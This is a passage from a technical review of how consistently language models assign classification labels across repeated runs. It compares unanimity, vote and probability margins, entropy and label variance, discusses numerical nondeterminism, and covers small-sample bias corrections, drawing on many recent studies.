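Atil and colleagues carried out an early systematic study of this kind. Across their five models and eight tasks, with worked examples in the prompt, the unanimity rate for parsed answers ranged from 7% for Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics to 99.6% for GPT-4o on two logic tasks. GPT-4o's rate on college mathematics was only 50%, so a model's unanimity rate on one task is not a safe guide to its rate on another.

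They also calculated the best possible accuracy, which counts a question as correct if at least one of the ten runs got it right, and the worst possible accuracy, which requires all ten to be right. For GPT-4o on college mathematics, these were 88% and 44%, so the model got 44% of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others. Half of the questions received more than one answer, so the model must have given different wrong answers, and never the right one, to another 6%.

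The largest gap was Mixtral's on college mathematics, between 75% and 3%. These figures combine the best or worst answer to each question across runs, and no actual run came near either. The median accuracy was 31.5%, and across the whole study the accuracy of complete runs varied by at most about 15 points. The gap also widens with the number of runs, for the same reason that unanimity falls.

Atil and colleagues point out that instability accumulates when software chains several classifications together. If a dialogue system makes four in a row, each 95% stable, all four will be stable only about 81% of the time, assuming the instabilities are independent.

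Unanimity was generally higher in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study asked 14 models, which now look dated, whether each of 1,350 news articles would have a positive or negative effect on a company's share price, with five runs at temperature 0. The abstract gives a unanimity rate of 90% to 98%, but in the detailed results five of the 14 models were below 90%. The lowest was DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, a small reasoning model, at 76.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 86%.

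Megahed and colleagues calculated five chance-corrected coefficients, which were almost identical for most models. For DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, for example, three of them were 0.85. The coefficients were so similar largely because the researchers had selected equal numbers of positive and negative articles from a collection that was 71% positive, and the different corrections for chance are nearly equal when labels are balanced. Their results are therefore little help in choosing a coefficient for data with a rare label.

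The researchers handled invalid answers in two ways, dropping them or counting them as disagreements. Under the second rule, an article with three invalid answers and two "positive" labels has an agreement of 40%. If "invalid" counted as a label, it would be the majority label and agreement would be 60%. About 2.4% of all answers were invalid, but more than 6% were for two of the small models, so the rule has some effect on their scores. When labels tied, the researchers chose one at random.

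*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* uses a looser test than unanimity. The model counts as "sure" of a question if at least nine of ten runs give the same answer. These are some of the results on a general knowledge test with four options per question:

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
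| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96% | 91% | 87% |

Accuracy hardly varied between runs, even when many individual answers did. Llama-3-8B-instruct failed the test on half of the questions at temperature 1, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy over the ten runs was 0.3 percentage points. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so a stable accuracy score is not evidence that the individual labels are stable.

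The paper interprets nine matching answers in ten as "0.99-consistency", the performance of a source that is right 99% of the time. Ten runs are too few to support this, because an item whose main label has a probability of only 0.9 still passes the test 74% of the time, compared with 99.6% for an item at 0.99. A model can also pass with one completely failed run, since each question may have one deviant answer. For Mixtral-8x7B, the standard deviation of accuracy is about 10 points at two of the temperatures, while no other model listed for this test exceeds 0.7. One failed run or a misprint could explain this.

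In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Mixtral-8x7B passed the nine-in-ten test on at least 98% of questions at every temperature, including 1.0. In Atil and colleagues' study, the same model was among the least stable, even at temperature 0. The two studies used different tests and questions, but the most likely reason for the difference is answer length. The first study asked for the letter first and cut most answers off after three tokens, so there was almost no text before the label that could vary.

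In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) tested six more recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The models sorted 428 software problem reports into three classes: faults in the project's own code, faults with an outside cause, and reports that did not describe a fault. With three prompts per model and three runs at temperature 0.2, the unanimity rate ranged from 81.5% to 97.2% and kappa from 0.804 to 0.963. When all three runs gave different labels, the researchers chose the label with the highest probability in the model's written answer and broke any remaining ties alphabetically.

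They also report that at least two of the three runs agreed on 98.8% to 100% of the reports, and conclude that a single run rarely decided the majority label. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because random guessing among three labels would produce at least two matching answers 78% of the time. On average, about 10% of the reports had a two-to-one vote. If the model's true probabilities of giving those two labels were also two to one, a second set of three runs would produce the same majority label only 74% of the time.

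All three runs agreed on 94.1% of the faults in the project's own code and 91.9% of the reports that were not faults, but on only 80.1% of the faults with an outside cause. An overall rate of about 90% does not show this difference, which matters to anyone looking for faults with an outside cause.

A headline figure can be even more misleading. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) asked 12 models which of two arguments was better, for 13,952 pairs, with three runs at temperature 1. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Tie". Mistral-22B with worked examples gave the same label in all three runs for just 35% of pairs, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16. In the abstract, they describe the labels as stable and give 7.75% as the highest share of cases with different labels. That figure comes from the same model and prompt, but it counts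 only the pairs that received three different labels in three runs.

Ocampo and colleagues recorded "Tie" when no label had a majority. A pair of arguments that the model consistently rated as equal therefore gets the same label as a pair on which its three answers all differed.

At the other extreme, some results look too stable. In 17 of the 36 combinations of model and prompt, all three runs agreed on every one of the 13,952 pairs, for each of three aspects of quality. Even if the leading label had a probability of 99.9% on every pair, about 42 pairs should have changed label in each set of three runs. The results for Olmo2-32B with worked examples are even stranger, because its average unanimity rate of 81% and standard deviation of 33 points are possible only if the rate was 100% on two aspects and about 43% on the third. A technical cause, such as a repeated random seed or a temperature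 setting that had no effect, is more plausible than perfect stability in some cases but not others.

Ocampo and colleagues conclude that small models are generally the most stable, but the other studies give this little support. Megahed and colleagues found similar consistency in smaller and larger models from the same provider, except for the DeepSeek models, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* found small models clearly less stable. Ocampo and colleagues found Llama 3.1 8B perfectly stable at temperature 1, but Reiter and colleagues, using the same temperature, found it the least stable of seven models, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.80. The tasks differ, but that is unlikely to explain why no label changed across Ocampo and colleagues' three runs. Repeating a few hundred pairs with new seeds would show whether those runs were independent.

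## The margin between the two leading labels

### Vote margin

The *vote margin* is the share of an item's runs that gave the most frequent label minus the share that gave the second most frequent. It shows how close another label came to replacing the leading one, which the majority share does not. Item 4 received A in six of its ten runs and B in four, so its vote margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Item 5 also received A six times, but B and C only twice each, so its margin is 0.4.

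Multiplying the margin by the number of runs and dividing by two gives the number of runs that would have to switch from the leading label to the second one to produce a tie. This number is one for item 4, two for item 5 and three for item 3.

| Item | Runs with A, B, C | Vote margin | True label | True label's share minus the best wrong label's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 0, 0 | 1 | A | 1 |
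| 2 | 10, 0, 0 | 1 | B | −1 |
| 3 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.6 | B | −0.6 |
| 4 | 6, 4, 0 | 0.2 | A | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6, 2, 2 | 0.4 | A | 0.4 |

The last column shows a different quantity that is sometimes also called the vote margin. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the term for the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. This quantity is negative when the majority label is wrong, and calculating it requires the true labels. The vote margin in the third column is calculated from the runs alone, so it cannot distinguish item 1 from item 2.

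With two labels, the vote margin is twice the majority share minus one, so it adds no information. It becomes useful with three or more labels, as with items 4 and 5, which have the same majority share. Invalid outputs count as a label here too.

### Probability margin and stated confidence

The model computes a probability for each candidate token before the software draws one, and some providers let users read these probabilities. The *probability margin* is the model's probability for its top label minus its probability for the second, read from a single run. If these probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, the margin is 0.46.

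*LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference between the log-probabilities of the two leading labels instead of the difference between the probabilities themselves. At temperature 1, the log difference equals the gap between the two labels' scores, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. The log difference separates items that the probability margin treats as nearly equal. Probabilities of 99% and 1% give a probability margin of 0.98 and a log difference of 4.6 nats, while 99.99% and 0.01% give 0.9998 and 9.2 nats.

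Stated confidence is a score that the model writes out when asked how sure it is. Because the score is generated text, it can change between runs, and it need not match the label probabilities. Farr and colleagues compared stated confidence with the log gap on three social science tasks with three models. They sorted the labels from least to most confident by each measure and calculated how quickly a person checking them in that order would find the errors. A random order would score 50, and a perfect order would score between about 79 and 89, depending on the model's error rate. The log gap averaged 64.2, compared with 55.0 for confidence stated as a number and 55.6 for confidence stated in words. For GPT-4o alone, the stated number did about as well as the log gap on two of the three tasks.

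### When one run can replace many

If the model gives its label immediately, as a single token, only the draw of that token is random. When A has a probability of 60% and B of 40%, the vote margin over repeated runs will approach the probability margin of 0.2 as the number of runs grows. The token probabilities from one run therefore give the whole label distribution, and the formulas for label variance and entropy apply to them directly. They are also more precise than a handful of votes. Ten runs on this item have an 18% chance of splitting eight to two or more unevenly, which would make the item look much more stable than it is.

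However, the probabilities are for tokens, and several tokens can express the same label. Suppose "No" has a probability of 40%, "Yes" 35% and "yes" 20%. "No" is the most probable token, but the label "yes" has a total probability of 55% across its two spellings. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) argues more generally that a meaning's probability should be the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it.

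The sum applies to runs at the same temperature as the probabilities. At temperature 0, every run in this example would return "No", although "yes" is the more probable label at temperature 1. For any temperature above 0, the probabilities have to be converted to that temperature before they are added.

The margin is harder to compute when labels span several tokens. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) gives the example of "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which begin the same way, so the first token cannot separate them. Arranging the labels as a tree of tokens and querying the model at each branch solves this. The first token can also be misleading when it differs between labels. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the model splits "SUPPORTS" into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and "REFUTES" into "REF" and "UTES".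 In rare cases, the most probable first token belonged to one label while the other label was more probable as a whole. This can happen because a short token such as "S" also begins many other words.

The other obstacle is limited access to token probabilities. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at the time. *MoVa* (2025), which labels texts for moral values, rescales the probabilities of the two possible labels to add up to 1. If the second label is not among the top 20, it gives the first a probability of exactly 1. That is a reasonable approximation for a probability margin but not for a log gap, which would become infinite. A missing token can have any probability up to the lowest one listed, so the log gap has a known minimum and should be recorded as "at least" that value. When a provider returns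 no probabilities, repeated runs are the only option.

### Margins after a chain of reasoning

If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of a label given only the text to classify is

P(label | text) = Σᵣ P(r | text) · P(label | text, r)

where r runs over every chain of reasoning the model could write. A single run contains one r and shows only the last factor for that r. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) treats these as two kinds of uncertainty, one about the answer before any reasoning exists and one about the answer given a particular chain. In the earlier example, where half of the chains end with 99% for A and half with 99% for B, every run has a probability margin of 0.98, while the vote margin over many runs is close to 0.

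*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) approximates the sum using only the reasoning tokens that matter most to the answer. It replaces these tokens one at a time with plausible alternatives, which gives about seven variants on average. These variants of one chain are a narrow sample, because a new run may take a completely different approach to the question.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the margin between the leading labels when runs disagree. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without special training for reasoning, answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each, writing about 600 tokens of reasoning before choosing one of four letters. The margin was the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the best alternative. Among answers that differed from the question's most frequent answer, the median margin was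 at least 20.4 nats, so the chosen letter was typically over 700 million times as probable as the next. At least three quarters of these answers had margins above 10 nats, or about 22,000 to one. If disagreement between runs came from near-ties at the final token, these margins should have been narrow. Bahuguna set the thresholds for this test in advance and ran it once, on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

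The margins also did not help choose between conflicting answers to the same question. Across all questions, 82% of correct answers and 76% of wrong ones had margins above 10 nats, but Bahuguna found no detectable difference in margin between correct and wrong answers within a question. All of these results come from one model, because an attempt to repeat the test on a second model produced data that Bahuguna could not evaluate.

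Reasoning also narrows the spread of score probabilities in models that grade texts. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 9, with and without a short explanation first. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of the score distribution was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Wang and colleagues think the model loses its initial uncertainty by committing to one line of reasoning. Their result alone could also mean that reasoning resolves the uncertainty, so that repeated runs would agree. Bahuguna's data contradict that explanation for Qwen2.5-7B, whose runs had wide margins and still disagreed.

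When models reason about questions on images, they often mention the answer before formally giving it, which makes the final tokens easy to predict and explains some of the extra probability. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested this by blanking out these mentions and recalculating the probability of the same answer. The paper scored how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Blanking out the answer raised the score with reasoning to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On this task, much of the final probability therefore measured consistency with what the model had already written.

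Welch and colleagues also calculated the majority share over ten runs. Reasoning made it a better guide to correctness on three of their four data sets, but a much worse one on the fourth, where the task was to identify the breed of a cat or dog. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that a high answer probability in Qwen3-8B was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning switched off, but of a wrong answer with reasoning switched on.

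For models that reason before choosing a label, the margin from a single run cannot replace repeated runs. Averaging the final label probabilities over several runs estimates the label distribution slightly more precisely than counting labels. The gain is negligible when almost every final probability is close to 0 or 1, as in Bahuguna's data.

### When numerical error can change the top label

At temperature 0, a label can change only if small numerical errors reorder the scores. Suppose these errors move each score by at most e. In the worst case, the leading score z₁ falls to z₁ − e and a rival score z₂ rises to z₂ + e. The rival can catch up only if

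z₂ + e ≥ z₁ − e, which means z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2e

Suppose the two leading labels score 12.4 and 12.3. Errors of up to 0.04 in each score cannot change their order, because the worst case is 12.36 against 12.34. Errors of up to 0.06 can, because the worst case is 12.34 against 12.36. In general, if each score can be off by up to e, a gap of less than 2e makes a change possible but not certain, since the errors may be small or may move both scores in the same direction. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that a rival overtakes the leader exactly when the rival's error minus the leader's error is greater than the gap.

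The size of the errors depends mainly on the number format. Most models run in BF16 or FP16, which both use 16 bits per number, though BF16 rounds more coarsely than FP16. FP32 uses 32 bits and rounds far more finely than either. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced different text across configurations on over 90% of the problems in the mathematics test MATH500. In FP32, it did so on 2.2%.

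An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how close the competing tokens can be. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from there. Full FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and converting its parameters to FP32 just before each calculation. This kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

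Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU. Across their models, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different texts. They examined 100 mathematics prompts in detail with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Where the texts diverged, the gap between the two leading scores averaged 0.039, compared with 5.7 at matching positions in texts that stayed the same. The flip condition makes a small gap at the point of divergence almost inevitable. The more informative finding is that the numerical errors inside the network were about equally large in both groups, so near-ties, rather than unusually large errors, determined which texts changed.

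That suggested repeating the last step of the score calculation in FP32 only when the gap is below 0.001, which happens for about 1% of tokens. Doing so raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to generation time. In 29 of the 59 prompts that had diverged, the gap was too wide to trigger the recalculation. The gain in identical texts was 36 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B but only 3 for Qwen2.5-3B, and it disappeared when the server processed eight or more requests together.

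In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tried to make near-ties rarer through training. They first ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on texts processed alone and then in batches of 32. The leading token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions. All 62 had a gap below 0.05 between the two leading tokens, although only 4.3% of all predictions had gaps that small.

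They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for every gap below a target width. They set the target at twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured noise, reasoning that one score may fall while the other rises. But the noise they measured was the change in the gap, which already combines both errors, so their reasoning supports a target half as wide. The doubled target still gave the best trade-off between fewer near-ties and worse predictions in four of the six models they tested.

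Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the share of answers that changed with batch size from 53.8% to 38.1%, and the number of changed tokens from 197 to 128. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes occurred at the same typical gap as before, because training does not affect rounding errors. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems. The penalty may also make margins less useful as a measure, because it widens the gap whichever token leads, so a model trained this way may have wide margins even on ambiguous texts.

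### From changes in text to changes in labels

These three studies mostly count changes in generated text, and a long text has many more chances to change than a label. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's first measurement, 0.19% of predictions changed. At that rate, if changes were independent, 43% of 300-token texts would contain at least one change, compared with 0.19% of one-token labels. But that rate may not hold for labels, because the gap between the two leading labels depends on how clear-cut the item is. A collection of borderline items could have far more unstable labels.

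Du and colleagues found that a model's texts sometimes differed between formats much more often than its answers did. TinyLlama wrote identical texts in both formats for 41% of the mathematics prompts but reached the same final number for 58%. On programming problems, only 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B's texts were identical, but 97.6% of its programs had the same test result. Accuracy, by contrast, can hide changes in the answers. On 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right 27 times in one format and 28 times in the other, yet it solved 19 problems in only one of the two. Neither text comparison nor accuracy can therefore replace a count of the labels that changed.

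Yuan and colleagues also changed the computing setup between runs, as did Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues got identical results every time when they kept the number format and all other settings fixed. Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can therefore avoid some of this variation. Users of a hosted model cannot see or fix these settings, so a change of setup would look to them like ordinary variation between runs.

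If the label is the first token and its probabilities are available, the flip condition can be used to check whether a label is likely to change between runs. For Qwen2.5-0.5B in BF16, batching changed the gap by more than 0.375 in one prediction in a thousand. With two labels, a gap of 0.375 corresponds to probabilities of 59% and 41%. At temperature 0, a label with a wider lead than that should almost never change. At temperature 1, two runs on an item with those probabilities would disagree 48% of the time. The threshold comes from one small model on one type of GPU, so other systems need their own measurement.

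The test does not work for a model that reasons before it answers, because every token of the reasoning would also have to pass it. Yuan and colleagues found that near-ties are common in the output of reasoning models. One changed token early in the reasoning can lead to a different label, which may have just as wide a margin as the old one.

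## When the measures agree and when they rank items differently

### Two labels

With two labels, the majority share m determines the whole label distribution, because the other label must have the remaining share, 1 − m. Substituting these shares into the definitions gives

Label variance = 1 − m² − (1 − m)² = 2m(1 − m)

Vote margin = m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

Label entropy = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

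The majority share m lies between 0.5 and 1. The margin rises with m. Label variance changes at the rate 2 − 4m and entropy at the rate log₂((1 − m)/m). Both rates are negative when m is above 0.5, so both measures fall as m rises. An item with a higher majority share than another therefore also has a wider margin, lower variance and lower entropy, so all four measures rank the items identically.

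All four measures rank the items of a yes-or-no task in the same order, so a paper that reports all four for each item has only one piece of evidence. When Nakamura and colleagues switched from label variance to entropy for their yes-or-no labels, the order of the texts could not change, so the second analysis only checked whether the averages depend on the formula. The rankings are guaranteed to match only when there are exactly two possible outcomes, and a yes-or-no task has three if refusals count as a label.

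An earlier version of this link dates from 2000. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, considered classifiers trained on different samples of data, but the algebra is the same for repeated runs. Domingos's variance, written V′ here, is one minus the majority share. The bias B is 0 if the majority label is correct and 1 if it is wrong. With two labels and no errors in the true labels, the true label's share minus the wrong label's share is

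M = (2B − 1)(2V′ − 1)

For item 4, B is 0 and V′ is 0.4, so M is (−1)(−0.2) = 0.2. For item 3, B is 1 and V′ is 0.2, so M is (1)(−0.6) = −0.6. The size of M is the vote margin, and its sign shows whether the majority label is right.

The identity was relevant to a dispute about why combining many classifiers by voting works so well. Leo Breiman explained it through bias and variance, and Robert Schapire and colleagues through margins. Domingos pointed out that, with two labels, one side's quantities can be calculated from the other's.

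### Three or more labels

With three or more labels, the measures can rank items differently. The table repeats items 3, 4 and 5 and adds an invented item 6, which received A seven times, B twice and C once.

| Item | Runs with A, B, C | Majority share | Vote margin | Label variance | Label entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.722 |
| 6 | 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.157 |
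| 4 | 6, 4, 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.971 |
| 5 | 6, 2, 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.371 |

Item 3 is the most stable by every measure, but the four measures rank the items in four different orders. Items 4 and 5 tie on majority share. Item 5 is less stable than item 4 by label variance and entropy, but more stable by vote margin. Item 6 is more stable than item 4 by every measure except entropy, where item 6 scores higher because of its single C.

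The vote margin ranks items 4 and 5 in the opposite order to label variance and entropy, and the same happens with any two three-label items that have the same majority share but split the remaining runs differently. Moving runs from the third label to the runner-up narrows the margin, which indicates less stability. It also concentrates the minority runs on one label, which lowers variance and entropy and so indicates more stability.

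The measures are less likely to rank items differently when there are few runs. Zhang and colleagues, who ran each query five times, describe consistency and entropy as monotonically related, so that high consistency implies low entropy. Five runs can be divided among labels in only seven ways, and majority share and entropy never rank any two of these splits in opposite orders, though entropy separates some splits that have the same majority share. With six runs, the two measures can disagree. A four-one-one split has a higher majority share than a three-three split (0.67 against 0.5) but also a higher entropy (1.25 bits against 1).

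### Choosing a measure by its question

Label variance suits work that uses labels from a single run, because it is the probability that another run would give an item a different label. The majority share is the probability that a single run gives the item its most common label.

The margin suits someone who plans to keep only the majority label, because the runner-up is usually the label most likely to replace it. It does not depend on how the remaining runs are split among the other labels. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) divides the margin by its standard error to test whether the leading answer would still lead after unlimited runs. The test treats the two leading shares as independent, but they are not, since a run that goes to one label cannot go to the other. Allowing for this raises the standard error for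 item 5 from 0.20 to 0.25, so the margin of 0.4 falls from 2.0 standard errors to 1.6, just below the usual threshold of 1.64 for a one-sided test.

Entropy is useful for measuring how widely the labels scatter, including labels that appear only once or twice. It is a poor guide to how secure the majority label is. For example, item 6 has a higher entropy than item 4, but its majority label has a much larger lead.

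All four measures describe an item, not a particular label that a run gave it. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which concerns models that translate questions into database queries, proves this for entropy. If four of five runs agree, the paper's entropy-based score is 0.69 whether the user received the common answer or the odd one out. Using the share of runs that gave the user's answer fixes this, since the score is then 0.8 for the common answer and 0.2 for the odd one. The difference seldom mattered in the paper's data, as expected when most answers belong to the majority.

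### Averages over items

Studies usually report averages over many items, and the averages of different measures can conflict even when there are only two labels. The two collections used earlier to show how unanimity falls with more runs are an example. In the polarised collection, 64% of the items always get the same label and 36% get each label with probability 0.5. In the uniform collection, every item gets one label with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The table compares the two collections' averages, calculated from these probabilities.

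| Measure | Polarised collection | Uniform collection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean label variance | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Mean label entropy (bits) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Mean majority probability | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mean margin | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Expected unanimity rate, ten runs | 64% | 35% |

The two collections are equally stable by label variance. The polarised one is more stable by entropy and unanimity, and less stable by majority share and margin. Each measure is a different function of m, so the measures can rank every pair of items the same way and still rank the two collections differently by their averages.

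A person could remove all the instability in the polarised collection by checking 36% of the items. The uniform collection has no such subset, but a vote over several runs would settle nearly every label.

With two runs per item, the labels agree 82% of the time in both collections, so the agreement rate cannot distinguish them. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) makes the corresponding point about correctness. Two calls per item determine the average chance of a correct answer and the average of that chance squared, but many different distributions of that chance across items have the same two averages.

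A paper should therefore report how many items had each split of votes. With ten runs, there are six possible splits for two labels, from 10-0 to 5-5, and fourteen for three labels. For the original five items, the paper would list two items at 10-0-0 and one each at 8-2-0, 6-4-0 and 6-2-2. Readers could calculate every measure from these counts. Faghih and colleagues report normalised entropy, label variance and majority share side by side for paraphrased questions, which gives readers more information than a single average but less than the counts would.

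### Which measure best predicts correct answers

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared how well three of the measures predict whether an answer is correct. They tested eight models, all now old, on nine sets of reasoning questions, with 40 runs per question at temperature 0.4. They treated each measure as the confidence in the majority answer and evaluated it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better.

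| Model | Majority share | Vote margin | Entropy-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.220 |

No measure was best in every case. Lyu and colleagues recommend the margin as a robust default, although the majority share has a slightly better average over the eight models (0.185 against 0.187). They suggest that the best measure may depend on whether a model's training used human feedback, but no two of their models differed only in this respect.

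These differences are weaker evidence about the measures than they seem, because the Brier score depends on the numerical scale as well as the ranking. One of the nine sets, StrategyQA, contains only yes-or-no questions, so the three measures must rank its questions identically for any given model and prompt unless some answers are invalid. Codex's Brier scores on it still differed, at 0.213 for the majority share, 0.256 for the margin and 0.353 for the entropy-based score. A question with a majority share of 0.8 has a margin of 0.6 and an entropy-based score of 0.28, and the Brier score treats each of these numbers as a probability of being correct.

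*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) gives another example of the same effect. It compares four confidence scores that are all increasing functions of the same token log-probability. All four had a rank correlation of 0.166 with correctness, but their expected calibration errors (the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence) ranged from 0.133 to 0.265.

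Differences in scale between the measures could also explain why the best measure varies between models. With two labels, the entropy-based score is never higher than the margin, and the margin is never higher than the majority share. A model whose runs agree more often than they are right will therefore tend to look better calibrated on measures that give lower scores. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that fits this explanation in *Mirror-Consistency*, where they compared five measures on two models and two sets of arithmetic problems, with 20 runs per problem. A different measure had the lowest calibration error in each of the four combinations. The entropy-based score was the worst for GPT-3.5-turbo on both sets. For Qwen-turbo, which was overconfident by majority share, the entropy-based score came first on one set and second on the other.

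Both studies also define the entropy-based score in an unfortunate way, dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers that appeared and subtracting the result from 1. Item 4 has two distinct labels and scores 0.03, while item 5 has three and scores 0.14, so item 5 looks more consistent even though its entropy is higher. An even split scores 0 whether it is between two answers or ten. The formula is also undefined when all the runs agree, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the software must set the score to 1 in that case.

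Comparing only the rankings avoids the problem of scale. The standard figure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, calculated it for a medical question-answering system in which Qwen3-8B answers each question eight times and looks up documents if the answers differ. They used the first eight answers to predict whether the system's final answer was correct. On three multiple-choice tests, the AUROC was 0.677, 0.698 and 0.640 for the majority share and 0.681, 0.703 and 0.641 for entropy. The measures could not differ much, because the first eight answers were unanimous on 55% to 59% of the questions, and these questions tie with one another on every measure.

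Entropy did better than the majority share in a task with free-text answers. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, asked GPT-4o-mini questions about a passage, ten times each, while removing more and more of it. Entropy explained up to 5.7 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy. Among 148 questions that depended on the passage, accuracy without it fell to 0.05 while the average majority share was still 0.52. This result is weaker evidence for entropy, because Van Buuren selected these questions partly for having high entropy without the passage and near-zero entropy with it.

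Majority share and entropy can diverge far more with free-text answers, where all ten answers can be different, than with a short list of labels. Most classification tasks are closer to multiple choice, and the multiple-choice results suggest that using one measure rather than the other will hardly affect which labels look likely to be wrong.

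## How many runs the measures need

With only a few runs, the measures make an unstable item look more stable than it is. Suppose a model gives an item label A half the time and label B half the time. Over three runs, the majority share of such an item averages 0.75, as in the earlier example, although its true value is 0.5. The other measures err in the same direction. These are the average results for the evenly split item:

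| Runs | Majority share | Vote margin | Label entropy (bits) | Label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| True value | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The majority share is too high because it is the share of whichever label comes out ahead, including any surplus that label got by chance. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a short proof that estimated entropy is too low on average. The entropy function curves downwards, so the average entropy of several noisy label distributions is lower than the entropy of their average.

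Adding runs reduces the error in some measures faster than in others. Four times as many runs cut the error in label variance and entropy to about a quarter, but only halve the error in the vote margin of an evenly split item. That item's true margin is 0, and its average measured margin falls to 0.1 only after about 64 runs. The majority share is much less biased on lopsided items. With label probabilities of 80% and 20%, three runs give an average majority share of 0.84 instead of 0.80.

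### Corrections for few runs

The bias in label variance can be corrected exactly. The formula also compares each run with itself, and these K comparisons out of K² always agree, which makes the result too low by a factor of (K − 1)/K. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes the bias for any number of labels. For the evenly split item with three runs, this gives 0.333 × 3/2 = 0.5. The corrected value equals the pairwise version of label variance.

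The corrected value is right on average but can be far off for a single item. For an evenly split item, the true value is 0.5, but three runs give either 0 or 0.667. Averaging over many items reduces this noise, but it would not have reduced the bias in the uncorrected value.

The usual correction for entropy, called Miller–Madow, dates from 1955. It adds a term that depends on the number of runs and on m, the number of different labels that appeared:

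corrected entropy = H + (m − 1) / (2K)

The added term is in nats, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. For the evenly split item, it raises the average from 0.69 to 0.87 bits with three runs and from 0.92 to over 0.99 bits with ten. The corrected entropy of a single item can still exceed 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. For example, a two-to-one split gets 1.16 bits.

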